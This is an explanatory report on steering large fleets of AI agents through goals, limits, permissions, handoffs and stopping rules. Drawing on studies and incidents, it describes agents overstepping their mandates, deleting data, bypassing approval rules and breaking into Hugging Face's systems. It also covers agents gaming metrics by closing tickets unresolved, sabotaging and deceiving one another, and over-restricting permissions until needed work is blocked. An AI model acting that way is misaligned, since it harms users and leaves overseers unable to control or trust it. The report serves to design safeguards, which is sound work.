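# Steering the outcomes of large fleets of AI agents without direct control

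## What an operator can and cannot control in a large fleet of agents

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out and reads the result, until it finishes or stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with firms in mid-2026, found that most companies still run agents singly or in short fixed sequences. But one person or organisation can now run thousands at once. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents run by the AI company OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids that had been open for roughly 90 years, according to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's test agents had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben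 (2026) notes in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that no person directed the individual steps of that attack, though people had chosen the task and built the containment that failed.

Suppose a company with 300 shops wants to cut its electricity bills, and an employee tells an AI agent, "Find a cheaper supplier for each of our shops." The agent could work through the shops in turn, or it could start 300 further agents, give each one a shop's bills, and collect their results. The 300 are subagents, and the agent that divides and assigns the work is an orchestrator. All 301 form a fleet, meaning many agents running at the same time for one operator, whether or not anyone intends them to cooperate. The operator is the person or organisation that launches and instructs the fleet, in this case the company.

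An operator can start subagents without programming. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, lists ordinary phrases that do this, such as "Research this in parallel."

The employee has handed over authority and responsibility along with the work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes both in its definition of delegation. The employee has let an agent approach suppliers in the company's name, perhaps without thinking about it, and the orchestrator has passed that permission on 300 times. An agent's mandate is what it has authority to do, including what it must refer back to a person. Subagents make mandates harder to keep track of. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) warned that each subagent is one more thing that can malfunction, that stopping an agent may mean stopping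 its subagents too, and that nobody had a method for telling when an agent had created one.

### Direct control and steering

Direct control means choosing or approving each action before an agent takes it. The employee has direct control if they read every email to every supplier before it goes out. Steering means shaping the outcome, the combined effect of everything the fleet does, without choosing each action, for example by setting a rule that no agent may sign a contract.

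People who work with even a single agent have given up most direct control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions involving some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and credited each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (the task, the general approach and the test for calling it finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (details such as which files to edit and which commands to run). A typical session had about four exchanges, and each instruction set off around ten actions, sometimes over a hundred.

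Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert. Sessions rated intermediate or higher in expertise reached verified success 28 to 33% of the time, versus 15% for novice sessions. Delegating more therefore does not seem to be careless. These results warrant some caution because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts.

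The study has a larger gap for fleets because it covers only interactive sessions, with a person present and typing. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, and most of the work of a fleet that runs for days is non-interactive. The human share of planning in a fleet is probably lower than 70%, because an orchestrator plans too. Reports from inside OpenAI fit the same broad division but don't establish the percentage. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning made up only a small part of what those agents did. But planning is a small part of most people's work too, so that finding does not show who made the plans.

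Many agents ask permission before acting, but this often gives the operator little real control, because people approve actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, even with only one agent in front of them. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. The sample is small and was not meant to represent all developers.

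### Why reading everything fails

In the roughly 88 hours it took to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages, or about 8.5 a second. One person spending ten seconds on each message would need 7,500 hours to read them all, which is nearly four working years.

A rich company could hire enough people to read every message, though it would be expensive. It would need 85 people reading at every moment, day and night, or about 255 on eight-hour shifts without breaks. But each reader would see only about one message in 85, with little idea of how it fitted the rest, and ten seconds is not long enough to judge a step in a difficult proof. If every message had to wait for approval, the fleet would slow to the speed of its readers. The readers would also see only the messages, while the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) in the process, some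 48,000 for every message sent.

A fleet can reach this point with far fewer than 10,000 agents. Four instructions in Anthropic's study led to about 40 actions. If each of the 300 shop agents takes that many, the employee has 12,000 actions to approve. At ten seconds each, that takes about 33 hours, most of a working week.

### The means of steering that remain

Engineers faced a version of this problem with autopilots and industrial robots. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns for the next round. Sheridan's machines mostly carried out goals or instructions that people had specified. Agents also work out how to reach the goal, so more is undecided at launch, but the operator still has six ways to steer them.

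| Means | What the operator can fix in advance | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result it wants and how to recognise it | How agents will read whatever the wording leaves vague |
| Limits | Actions that no agent may take, and decisions that need a person | Harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid |
| Resources | The number of agents, their running time, money, tools and access to data | What agents do with the resources they have |
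| Organisation and channels | Who assigns work, and which agents can pass information to which | What agents tell one another, and channels that nobody intended |
| Checks on results | The standard a result must meet, and who or what applies it | Faults outside the check, and damage done on the way to a good result |
| Correction and stopping | Who may redirect or halt the fleet, and on what signal | Whether anyone notices in time, and what nobody can undo |

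These controls differ a good deal in strength. An instruction to the shop agents not to sign contracts depends on every agent reading it as the company meant it. Withholding the company's signing credentials works however the agents read their instructions, unless one finds another way to commit the company. Plans are among the weaker controls. An operator can read and approve a plan before work starts, but according to *Waypoint* (2026), plans do not guarantee faithful execution.

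How much an operator can repair later depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues identify two relevant properties, how easily someone can verify the result and how far they can undo the effects. A mathematical proof does well on both. An operator cannot take back an email to a supplier, and as Chan and colleagues pointed out, an agent can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices the first. This is a strong reason to put effort in early, as experienced developers seem to have worked out for themselves. Park and colleagues watched 19 of them at work and then studied public discussions on Reddit, where developers described concentrating their effort on planning, delegating some supervision to other agents, and turning repeated advice into reusable instructions.

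### The delegate knows more than the operator

Economists call the difficulty of controlling a delegate the principal-agent problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI the classic definition from Jensen and Meckling (1976), in which a principal engages a delegate to perform a service and gives it some authority to decide. Where their interests or information differ, the principal spends resources on monitoring the delegate, and the delegate spends resources on binding itself with guarantees. A residual loss remains because the delegate still makes some decisions that the principal would have made differently.

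Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, separate two sorts of ignorance. Hidden information is what the principal cannot find out about the delegate before handing over the work. Hidden action is what it cannot see afterwards. They illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A good find is worth $2,000 to the employer and a poor one $500. A miner who works hard makes a good find two times in three, an idle one only one time in three, and the employer sees the find but not the effort. On a fixed wage, which the model sets at zero, the miner idles and the employer can expect

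1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.

In the model a bonus of $100 for a good find is just enough to make hard work worthwhile for the miner. The employer can then expect

2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433.

Hidden action is common in a fleet. Each agent works from limited text that its orchestrator may never see, its reasoning may be partly or wholly hidden, and nobody can simply read its intentions from the numbers inside the model. For example, a shop agent may find a large exit fee deep in a supplier's terms, yet the orchestrator receives only "saves 12%" and the employee sees only an average saving.

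Researchers disagree about whether agents also have goals that differ from their operators'. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which models deceived the people overseeing them, and argue that agents can acquire goals of their own. Tomašev and colleagues hold that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and put more weight on goals that people specified badly. An operator can plan without waiting for an answer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that competing interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a delegate to do what the principal does not want. Even a delegate with exactly the principal's incentives can do so, because the two have different information.

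### How far agents resemble employees

Many ordinary practices for managing staff also apply to agents. Reid and colleagues' examples are giving each role the least permission it needs, separating the power to start a consequential action from the power to approve it, and keeping records that someone can audit.

The gold mine's bonus would not work on agents, because a miner wants money and an agent has no wage, career or professional standing for the operator to act on. DeBardeleben calls this accountability asymmetry, meaning that the people and institutions around the system bear the consequences of a bad action, while the component that chose it has nothing at stake. DeBardeleben largely agrees that society can hold the company responsible, as it does with an autopilot, but adds that liability affects the agent only through what the company does beforehand. The company therefore has to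 turn liability into preventive controls, or it will matter only after something has gone wrong. Giving agents a stake in their own survival looks worse, since such an agent might hide its faults or resist shutdown. That leaves the operator with monitoring and with constraints built into the agent and its surroundings.

A fleet also differs from a human workforce because its agents can be copies of one another. A manager who gives 300 people a foolish instruction can expect a few of them to object, or at least to misunderstand it in different ways. Agents built on one model tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes, which is known as correlated behaviour. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when the company started 30 identical agents together on a game-building project, 18 picked the same name for their separate line of work. Copying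 also helps the operator, who can rehearse a task many times with the same agent before anything is at stake. The operator can even replace the whole workforce in the middle of a job, as OpenAI did when a better-trained version of its model became available during the mathematics run.

### Three kinds of result that nobody directed

Agents' freedom to take unplanned steps makes steering necessary, but it is also the reason to use a fleet. An operator who forbids every unplanned step also loses the welcome surprises. A shop agent might find that the company has been paying for a meter in a building it sold. OpenAI's agents settled a question about fluids without viscosity, and the result surprised the staff who had set the question and persuaded them to move resources to the related Navier–Stokes problem.

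Other results come from a harmful reading of the instruction. Anthropic gives the example "buy me new shoes", which carries unstated limits on size, price and delivery time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved. In the shops, "cheaper" could produce 300 low tariffs with ruinous exit fees. The attack on Hugging Face is at least partly a case of this, since on DeBardeleben's interpretation the system kept pursuing its assigned objective after the containment had failed. A better goal or a firmer limit can prevent a harmful reading, and an operator has a fair chance of finding one by testing a single agent and checking the results closely.

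Testing one agent will not reveal effects that arise only when agents interact. In another experiment, Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means to coordinate. The agents set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Asking often is a sensible way for a single agent to get a job through. The 300 shop agents could similarly flood a supplier that has only a few people answering enquiries, even though each agent would be following its instructions. To find such effects before launch, the operator has to run many agents together under the conditions they will share and measure their effect on the whole system.

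## Writing the goal, the limits and the conditions for stopping

An operator's instruction is rarely longer than a few sentences, and the agents decide whatever it leaves out. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the lead agent in the company's research product gave subagents assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions of the product also started 50 subagents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules about effort, such as using one agent and three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact.

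Later guidance keeps most of this and adds more about authority and stopping. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a subagent's brief should also state which actions it may take, what counts as success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. Claude Code itself now limits delegation to three layers and concurrent subagents to twenty by default, though one mode does not enforce the second limit.

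Permissions remain a weak point. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation among agents, require every assignment to make sense on its own, which should prevent some of the confusion of 2025. But under the same rules, subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions by default. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns against this, because an agent that summarises documents should not inherit the power to change them.

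### Exceeding a mandate without causing harm

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent produces the list, but without her authorisation it also archives several threads and deletes a few promotional emails. She has lost nothing of value, so the agent would pass a test for damage alone.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish exceeding authority from causing harm. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, measures how often agents exceed their authority, whether or not harm follows. Each task has a contract containing the user's instruction, the completion criteria, and the actions that fall outside the instruction. In one task, an agent may consult a programming forum about an error but may not post there in the user's name.

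Zhang and colleagues built 44 tasks from documented cases and varied them to make 242 more. They gave all 286 to four recent models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), for a total of 6,864 runs. No technical barrier stopped an agent from overstepping, and a simulated user answered any questions.

Agents went beyond their mandate in 1,315 runs (19.2%), with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. Completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its mandate, since 19.1% of completed runs included an overstep. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate. Tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm accounted for 36.6% of the oversteps, which a test that measured only harm would have missed.

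In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a tedious approved route when an easy shortcut was available, compared with 17.6% when an outsider had planted malicious instructions. Some of these ordinary pressures come from the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues list vague scope, an unclear stopping point, phrases with two sensible readings, and conflicting goals with no ranking.

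The 19.2% figure applies to limits that agents had to infer, because the designers checked that nothing the agents could see revealed the boundary. An operator who writes the limits down should do better. The tasks were also capped at five minutes and 35 turns, so the figure may not apply to a fleet that works for days.

A smaller part of the study suggests that a few trial runs would often show whether an instruction is bad. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times on each of the 24 combinations, and at least one run overstepped in 24.3% of those 720 cases. If every run had carried the same independent 19.2% risk, the figure would have been about 47%, so the oversteps seem to cluster in particular tasks.

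Complaints from users cover similar ground. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent departed from the way its user expected it to work. They found 6,623 reported failures in 23 categories, including these six:

| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
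| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Stopped before finishing | 301 | 4.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have carried on | 81 | 1.2% |
| Delegated beyond its authority, for example by starting needless subagents | 42 | 0.6% |

These counts of complaints are weak evidence of how common each failure is. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many participants had experienced it. The 42 reports of unsanctioned delegation may well be an undercount, because few users see the instructions an orchestrator gives its subagents. Still, users report agents straying from the task and failing to stop often enough that both are worth addressing in any instruction.

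### How limits disappear between agents

A limit that one agent would respect can get lost when the agent passes the work on. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 office tasks in which the user explicitly stated a limit. One task was to prepare a batch of supplier payments but issue none until the user approved. The agents had the tools to do both, and nobody tried to trick them. Agents working alone took a forbidden action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% in hierarchies, where supervisors divided the work and passed it down. The rate in hierarchies was 2.7% with one layer of supervisors and 19.8% with three.

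More than 70% of the lost limits disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the job. Hierarchies with more layers did not lose limits more often, but they had more agents that could then act without the limit. They also had more handoffs and more tool use, so the experiment doesn't show that depth alone caused the increase.

Agents took forbidden actions in 1.0% of tasks when GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, both led the hierarchy and did the work, and in 24.9% when it led cheaper workers. The leader dropped or weakened the limit about as often in both arrangements, but the stronger workers usually avoided the forbidden actions anyway. Many operators will want an expensive leader with cheap workers, and testing the leader's model by itself would not reveal this problem.

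*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the wording of a requirement changes when one agent hands work to another. In one case, a reviewing agent correctly notes that a document may not go out until the security team approves it. The handoff note still mentions the approval, but as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the document. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the study's handoffs had weakened or lost the requirement, and the next agent chose the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this problem constraint drift.

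Sun and colleagues repaired 64 handoff notes, nearly all of them damaged, by adding only four facts: that the action is not yet allowed, what would permit it, who can give that permission, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When the researchers left out only the first fact, the rate was 7.0%. The 85.2% is partly due to the set-up, because the receiving agents had instructions not to treat a mere caveat as an obstacle. The four facts are still a good template for writing any limit.

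Agents can lose facts as well as rules when they hand off work. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, gave agents simulated bank-compliance cases. Under an orchestrator, a weaker model lost 22 of 26 relevant facts that had to cross two handoffs, while a stronger one lost 1 of 18. The agents failed to refer a case that needed a person when a warning sign was lost, and referred a case unnecessarily when an innocent explanation was lost. Lost information may therefore cause some needless questions. Using a better model does not reliably prevent such losses, because GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or lost the user's limit in 44.7% of Xu and colleagues' multi-agent runs.

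Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, a separate component checked every pending action against the user's original request. This reduced forbidden actions with every combination of models and lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points on average. In the second, each agent passed on a set of permissions that the next could narrow but never widen. This eliminated forbidden actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the task required, because agents could not predict which permissions later work would need and removed too many.

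That result matters because shrinking permissions is standard advice. The scheme in *Bounded Agents* (2026) may avoid some of the trouble, because the infrastructure, rather than the agents, works out each reduction. It also sets ceilings on things like delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost, and these ceilings can only fall as work passes down.

Checking against the original request only works if the request was read correctly. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had an orchestrator list each requirement word for word, with a test that a program could apply. The list was then digitally signed so that any later change would be detected. Under attack, this cut the share of runs in which a violation got through from 69.4% to 9.0% on their main model. But a single hostile line inserted before the signing raised that share from 14.6% to 37.5%, because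 the signature can't detect errors already in the list. Extra checks on the list blocked those attacks but also refused 45.8% of harmless requests. For a large fleet, it seems worth having a person read the orchestrator's list before any subagent starts, since the list is short and every later check depends on it.

### Agents with incompatible orders

Clear instructions can also cause trouble if they contradict one another. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three agents built on the same model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic let each group work for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

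With every model, the agents soon came to see one another's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They interfered with one another's programs, shut one another out and disguised what they were doing. Some episodes ended by force, with one agent locking out the rest. Others ended when all but one agent withdrew, or when all three accepted a truce. Claude Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

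The 98% is only partly reassuring. Some truces came only after one agent had locked out the others and then relented. In several episodes the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their orders. One agent's reasoning shows it looking for measures of speed that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The agents ended the conflict by making a decision that belonged to whoever gave the orders. In many of the more successful episodes, they asked for a person to intervene.

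An orchestrator that hands out hundreds of assignments can easily produce a pair like this, and so can two departments of one company. Before launch, the operator should compare assignments that touch the same files, accounts or customers. Agents also need a rule for conflicts that this check misses. For example, if something keeps undoing an agent's work, the agent should assume that another agent has different orders, stop, and ask.

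### Choosing what to write and what to enforce

An operator can describe the result it wants or the steps for getting there. Describing the result suits open-ended work such as research, where Anthropic found that nobody can lay out the steps in advance. But agents can satisfy a measure without doing the job, like the agent that closed unresolved tickets to be quick, and a user in Mittal and colleagues' collection reported much the same. Prescribed steps are easier to check, but they go out of date and leave little room for a better idea. *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (Voloshin, 2026) recommends ordinary software instead of an agent if someone can draw the whole process as a flowchart. Voloshin runs a company that sells such engineering, but the advice is sensible. Most fleets do best with a stated result for the task as a whole and fixed steps for the few actions that spend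 money or are irreversible.

Limits can be written rules or hard permissions, which are technical barriers such as withholding the shop agents' signing credentials. Written rules have a poor record. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents, including one from July 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

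A written rule also won't prevent an honest mistake. In July 2026 several users reported that OpenAI's coding agent had deleted their files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a subagent that wiped most of a founder's home folder during a cleanup task. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, another user blames a wrong or incomplete folder location that one agent passed to a subagent. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that the deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a sealed-off area for it to work in. The model had meant to set up a temporary folder and deleted the home folder by mistake, which a rule against deleting people's files would not have prevented.

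Whoever sets hard permissions has to foresee what the work will require, and a misplaced restriction stops useful work. Many limits also depend on judgement, and no access setting can enforce "do not mislead the customer". An operator should therefore use hard permissions to prevent anything that would be unacceptable even once, and written rules for the rest.

A mandate can also be too broad. Voloshin imagines a small jeweller who asks an agent to "increase visibility" and ends up with commitments to large retailers that the business cannot fulfil. A narrow mandate prevents this, but it also prevents an agent from fixing the billing error behind half the complaints it answers, and it leaves people with more assignments to write and more questions to answer. One compromise is to let agents investigate and recommend widely but act narrowly. Their investigations still need monitoring when the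 material is private, because an agent can overreach through a series of steps that each look reasonable. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts such overreach into data, tools, scope and time. For example, an agent might read records it does not need or keep them after the task is over.

Operators also have to decide when agents should ask the user. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. This does not prove that asking caused the difference, and the simulated user was unusually helpful. It always replied, never tired of questions, and had instructions to refuse every listed overstep. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both asked something and overstepped, it asked only after the first overstep. "Ask if unsure" is therefore a weak rule. It is better to list the actions that an agent must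 ask about before taking them.

Escalation, passing a decision to someone with the authority to make it, takes that person's time. If each of 500 agents asks one question and each answer takes two minutes, the replies take nearly 17 hours. Tired people also approve things without reading them. But participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated needless asking among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale of five, and placed failure to ask among those that are both serious and hard to notice. They were answering for their own agents, mostly a few at a time. Needless questions matter more in a large fleet, though the operator can do a lot to reduce the problem by grouping identical questions and giving agents other work while they wait.

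Agents should also be allowed to report failure. OpenAI describes the break-in at Hugging Face as a by-product of its models' attempts to solve their tests. An agent has less reason to resort to a break-in if "I could not do this" is an acceptable result. Agents need stopping conditions for success, failure and running out of budget. A stopping condition is a stated circumstance in which an agent must end its work or ask a person.

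### Rewriting "cut our customer-support backlog"

Suppose a company with 12,000 open support tickets instructs 500 agents to "cut our customer-support backlog". The agents could follow this instruction in at least three harmful ways. They could close tickets without solving the problems, refund every unhappy customer to end disputes quickly, or keep new tickets from arriving by hiding the contact form or adding steps to it. All of these would cut the backlog, and a chart of open tickets would look the same as if the agents had helped everyone.

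A better mandate might read as follows. The names and amounts are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Goal | Deal with the 12,000 tickets open at 9 a.m. on Monday. A ticket counts as solved only when the customer confirms it. Report every other ticket as answered, passed to staff or unanswered. "Unanswered" is an acceptable result. |
| Prohibited means | Do not close a ticket without the customer's confirmation. Do not change how customers contact us. Do not copy customer records out of the support system. Do not promise anything that our published policy does not offer. You may not refund more than $30 on a ticket until Maria Lopez approves it. Until then, tell the customer that a person will decide, and go on to the next ticket. |
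| Budget | For the whole fleet: $15,000 in refunds, $5,000 in computing costs and 48 hours. |
| Subagents | Each subagent receives 24 named tickets, access to those customers' records only, and a word-for-word copy of this mandate. It may not start other agents. |
| Stopping | Pass a ticket to staff after three failed attempts. End all work when every ticket has a status, when any budget runs out, or when 50 customers have complained about a reply. If another agent's work conflicts with yours, stop and ask. Do not begin any follow-up or tidying. |
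| Person to ask | Maria Lopez, head of support, or Tom Reed when she is away. Combine identical questions. No reply does not mean yes. |

The refund rule includes Sun and colleagues' four facts, so a subagent that reads only that rule can still find out what it may not do, what would change that, whom to ask and how to carry on. The fleet-wide budget is needed because the $30 limit is far too generous by itself. An agent that refunded $30 on every ticket would spend $720, which a manager might not notice, but 500 agents doing the same would spend $360,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends that the combined budgets of subagents working at the same time never exceed what the parent has left. The payment system has to subtract each refund from one shared total before it approves the next, or two agents could both spend the last $30.

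eWeek's report supports the ban on tidying, because the user said the agent had finished the job correctly before it began a cleanup nobody had asked for.

The company can enforce much of this mandate with hard permissions. The payment system can block large refunds, the support system can limit each subagent to the 24 relevant records, and no agent needs access to the contact form's settings. A program outside the fleet should count the complaints and the confirmations, because agents that report their own success have an incentive to overstate it.

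Under the new wording, the count of solved tickets will understate what the fleet achieved, because many satisfied customers never reply. Staff will also have to close the tickets that customers never confirmed. The company could treat a week's silence as confirmation, but then an agent could get credit for solving a ticket by sending a reply so confusing that the customer gave up. Access to only 24 records also makes it harder for any agent to notice that hundreds of customers have the same problem. The orchestrator could look for such patterns in the subagents' reports and suggest a fix to Maria Lopez, if the reports include both the problem and the outcome.

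## Organising the agents and redirecting them while they work

How the operator connects the support agents largely determines whether they notice a problem that hundreds of customers share. There are three basic arrangements, and large fleets often combine them.

### Independent agents, a forum or a hierarchy

The company looking for cheaper electricity for its 300 shops could use any of the three. If it chooses independent agents, then before launch it gives each agent one shop's bills, provides no way for agents to contact one another, and decides how to combine the 300 answers. Each agent decides how to search and which tariff to recommend. An agent that misreads a tariff harms only one shop, but no other agent can correct the mistake. Agents also can't share useful discoveries, so if a supplier offers a discount to chains, every agent has to find that out for itself.

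With a forum, the company gives all the agents the same instruction and a place to post messages. The agents decide who takes which shop, what to share and whom to believe. News of the chain discount can reach all of them within minutes, but so can a false report that a supplier charges no exit fee. Each agent that repeats the false report makes it look better supported, and the error will last until some agent checks the supplier's terms.

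In a hierarchy, the company instructs an orchestrator and sets how many layers of agents may work beneath it. The orchestrator divides the job, writes the assignments and accepts or rejects the results, while the workers decide only how to do their own part. An orchestrator that compares 300 reports can spot the one that looks wrong. But if it misunderstands "cheaper", every assignment will contain the same mistake. Xu and colleagues' experiment showed how often the lead agent drops a user's limits when it restates the job.

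How much an uncorrected error matters depends on the task. Suppose 300 agents are each right 99% of the time. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99^300, or about 5%, and the company should expect about three shops to get bad advice. In a search for a proof, by contrast, one success is enough. If 20 separate groups each have a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Both calculations assume that agents fail independently. Agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so the real chance of at least one success is lower.

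### Several agents on one agent's budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements with a single agent, testing 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks: financial analysis, web research, office work, software repair, system administration and planning in the game Minecraft. The tools, prompts and overall computing budget were the same throughout, so the agents in a team had to share the budget that a single agent could use alone.

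In their version of the forum, agents debated in rounds until they agreed. The researchers also tried a hybrid, in which workers had an orchestrator and could contact one another directly. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Estimated error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
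| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. Independent agents failed at 63.0% of tasks and a single agent at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the column does not mean that independent agents were wrong 17 times as often. This estimate also had no statistically significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination. It is still plausible that independent agents did worst because nothing checked their work. The final step joined their answers without a vote or any comparison, and even a crude check might have removed some of the errors.

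Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, an orchestrator with workers solved 63.1% of tasks, while a single agent solved 34.9%. That work divides well, since one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings. In Minecraft, a single agent solved 56.8% of tasks, a team with an orchestrator 28.2% and independent agents 17.0%. A single agent could make one item in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it.

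Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to make the results worse if a single agent already solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical support for it weakened once they accounted for having only six sets of tasks. Trying one agent first takes few resources, though, and gives the operator a baseline for the fleet.

They also conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little capacity left to reason well. That is largely because the whole team shared an average of only 4,800 tokens per trial, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet used roughly 13 million tokens per agent. The study is a good guide to whether a fixed token budget is better given to one agent or split among several, but an operator who launches thousands of agents usually wants to know what a much larger budget would achieve, or how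 much sooner the work would finish.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a later study of small teams building web applications, also found a limit to efficiency. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that. An operator who cares more about speed than token use might still want more agents.

### Searching for software flaws with a forum

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a comparison between a forum and independent agents on a much larger budget. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). The forum agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. Each independent agent searched a part of the code that Anthropic had chosen.

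Using the model Claude Mythos Preview, the agents with the forum found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The forum agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their findings were outside the core code, and the independent agents were confined to that code. Anthropic judged the two methods comparably efficient at finding flaws within the core code.

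Much of the forum agents' advantage therefore seems to have come from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find. An operator could give independent agents that freedom too, though copies of one model might all search the same places. The forum agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. The experiment can't separate the benefit of specialising from the benefit of choosing where to look.

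The forum agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Someone who needs a particular piece of code examined, such as the part that handles payments, should assign it to an agent rather than rely on the forum agents to reach it. The choice of model also made a large difference. Agents using Opus 4.8 with a forum found 41 flaws.

### Eighty agents build a game

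An agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the other agents' searches. Building software is harder to divide among agents because the pieces have to fit together. In a second experiment, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository.

Some groups were told only to form teams and work together. Others received a list of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third version, one agent was the "CEO" and the rest were told to take assignments from it. These differences had little effect. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds unsuited to people.

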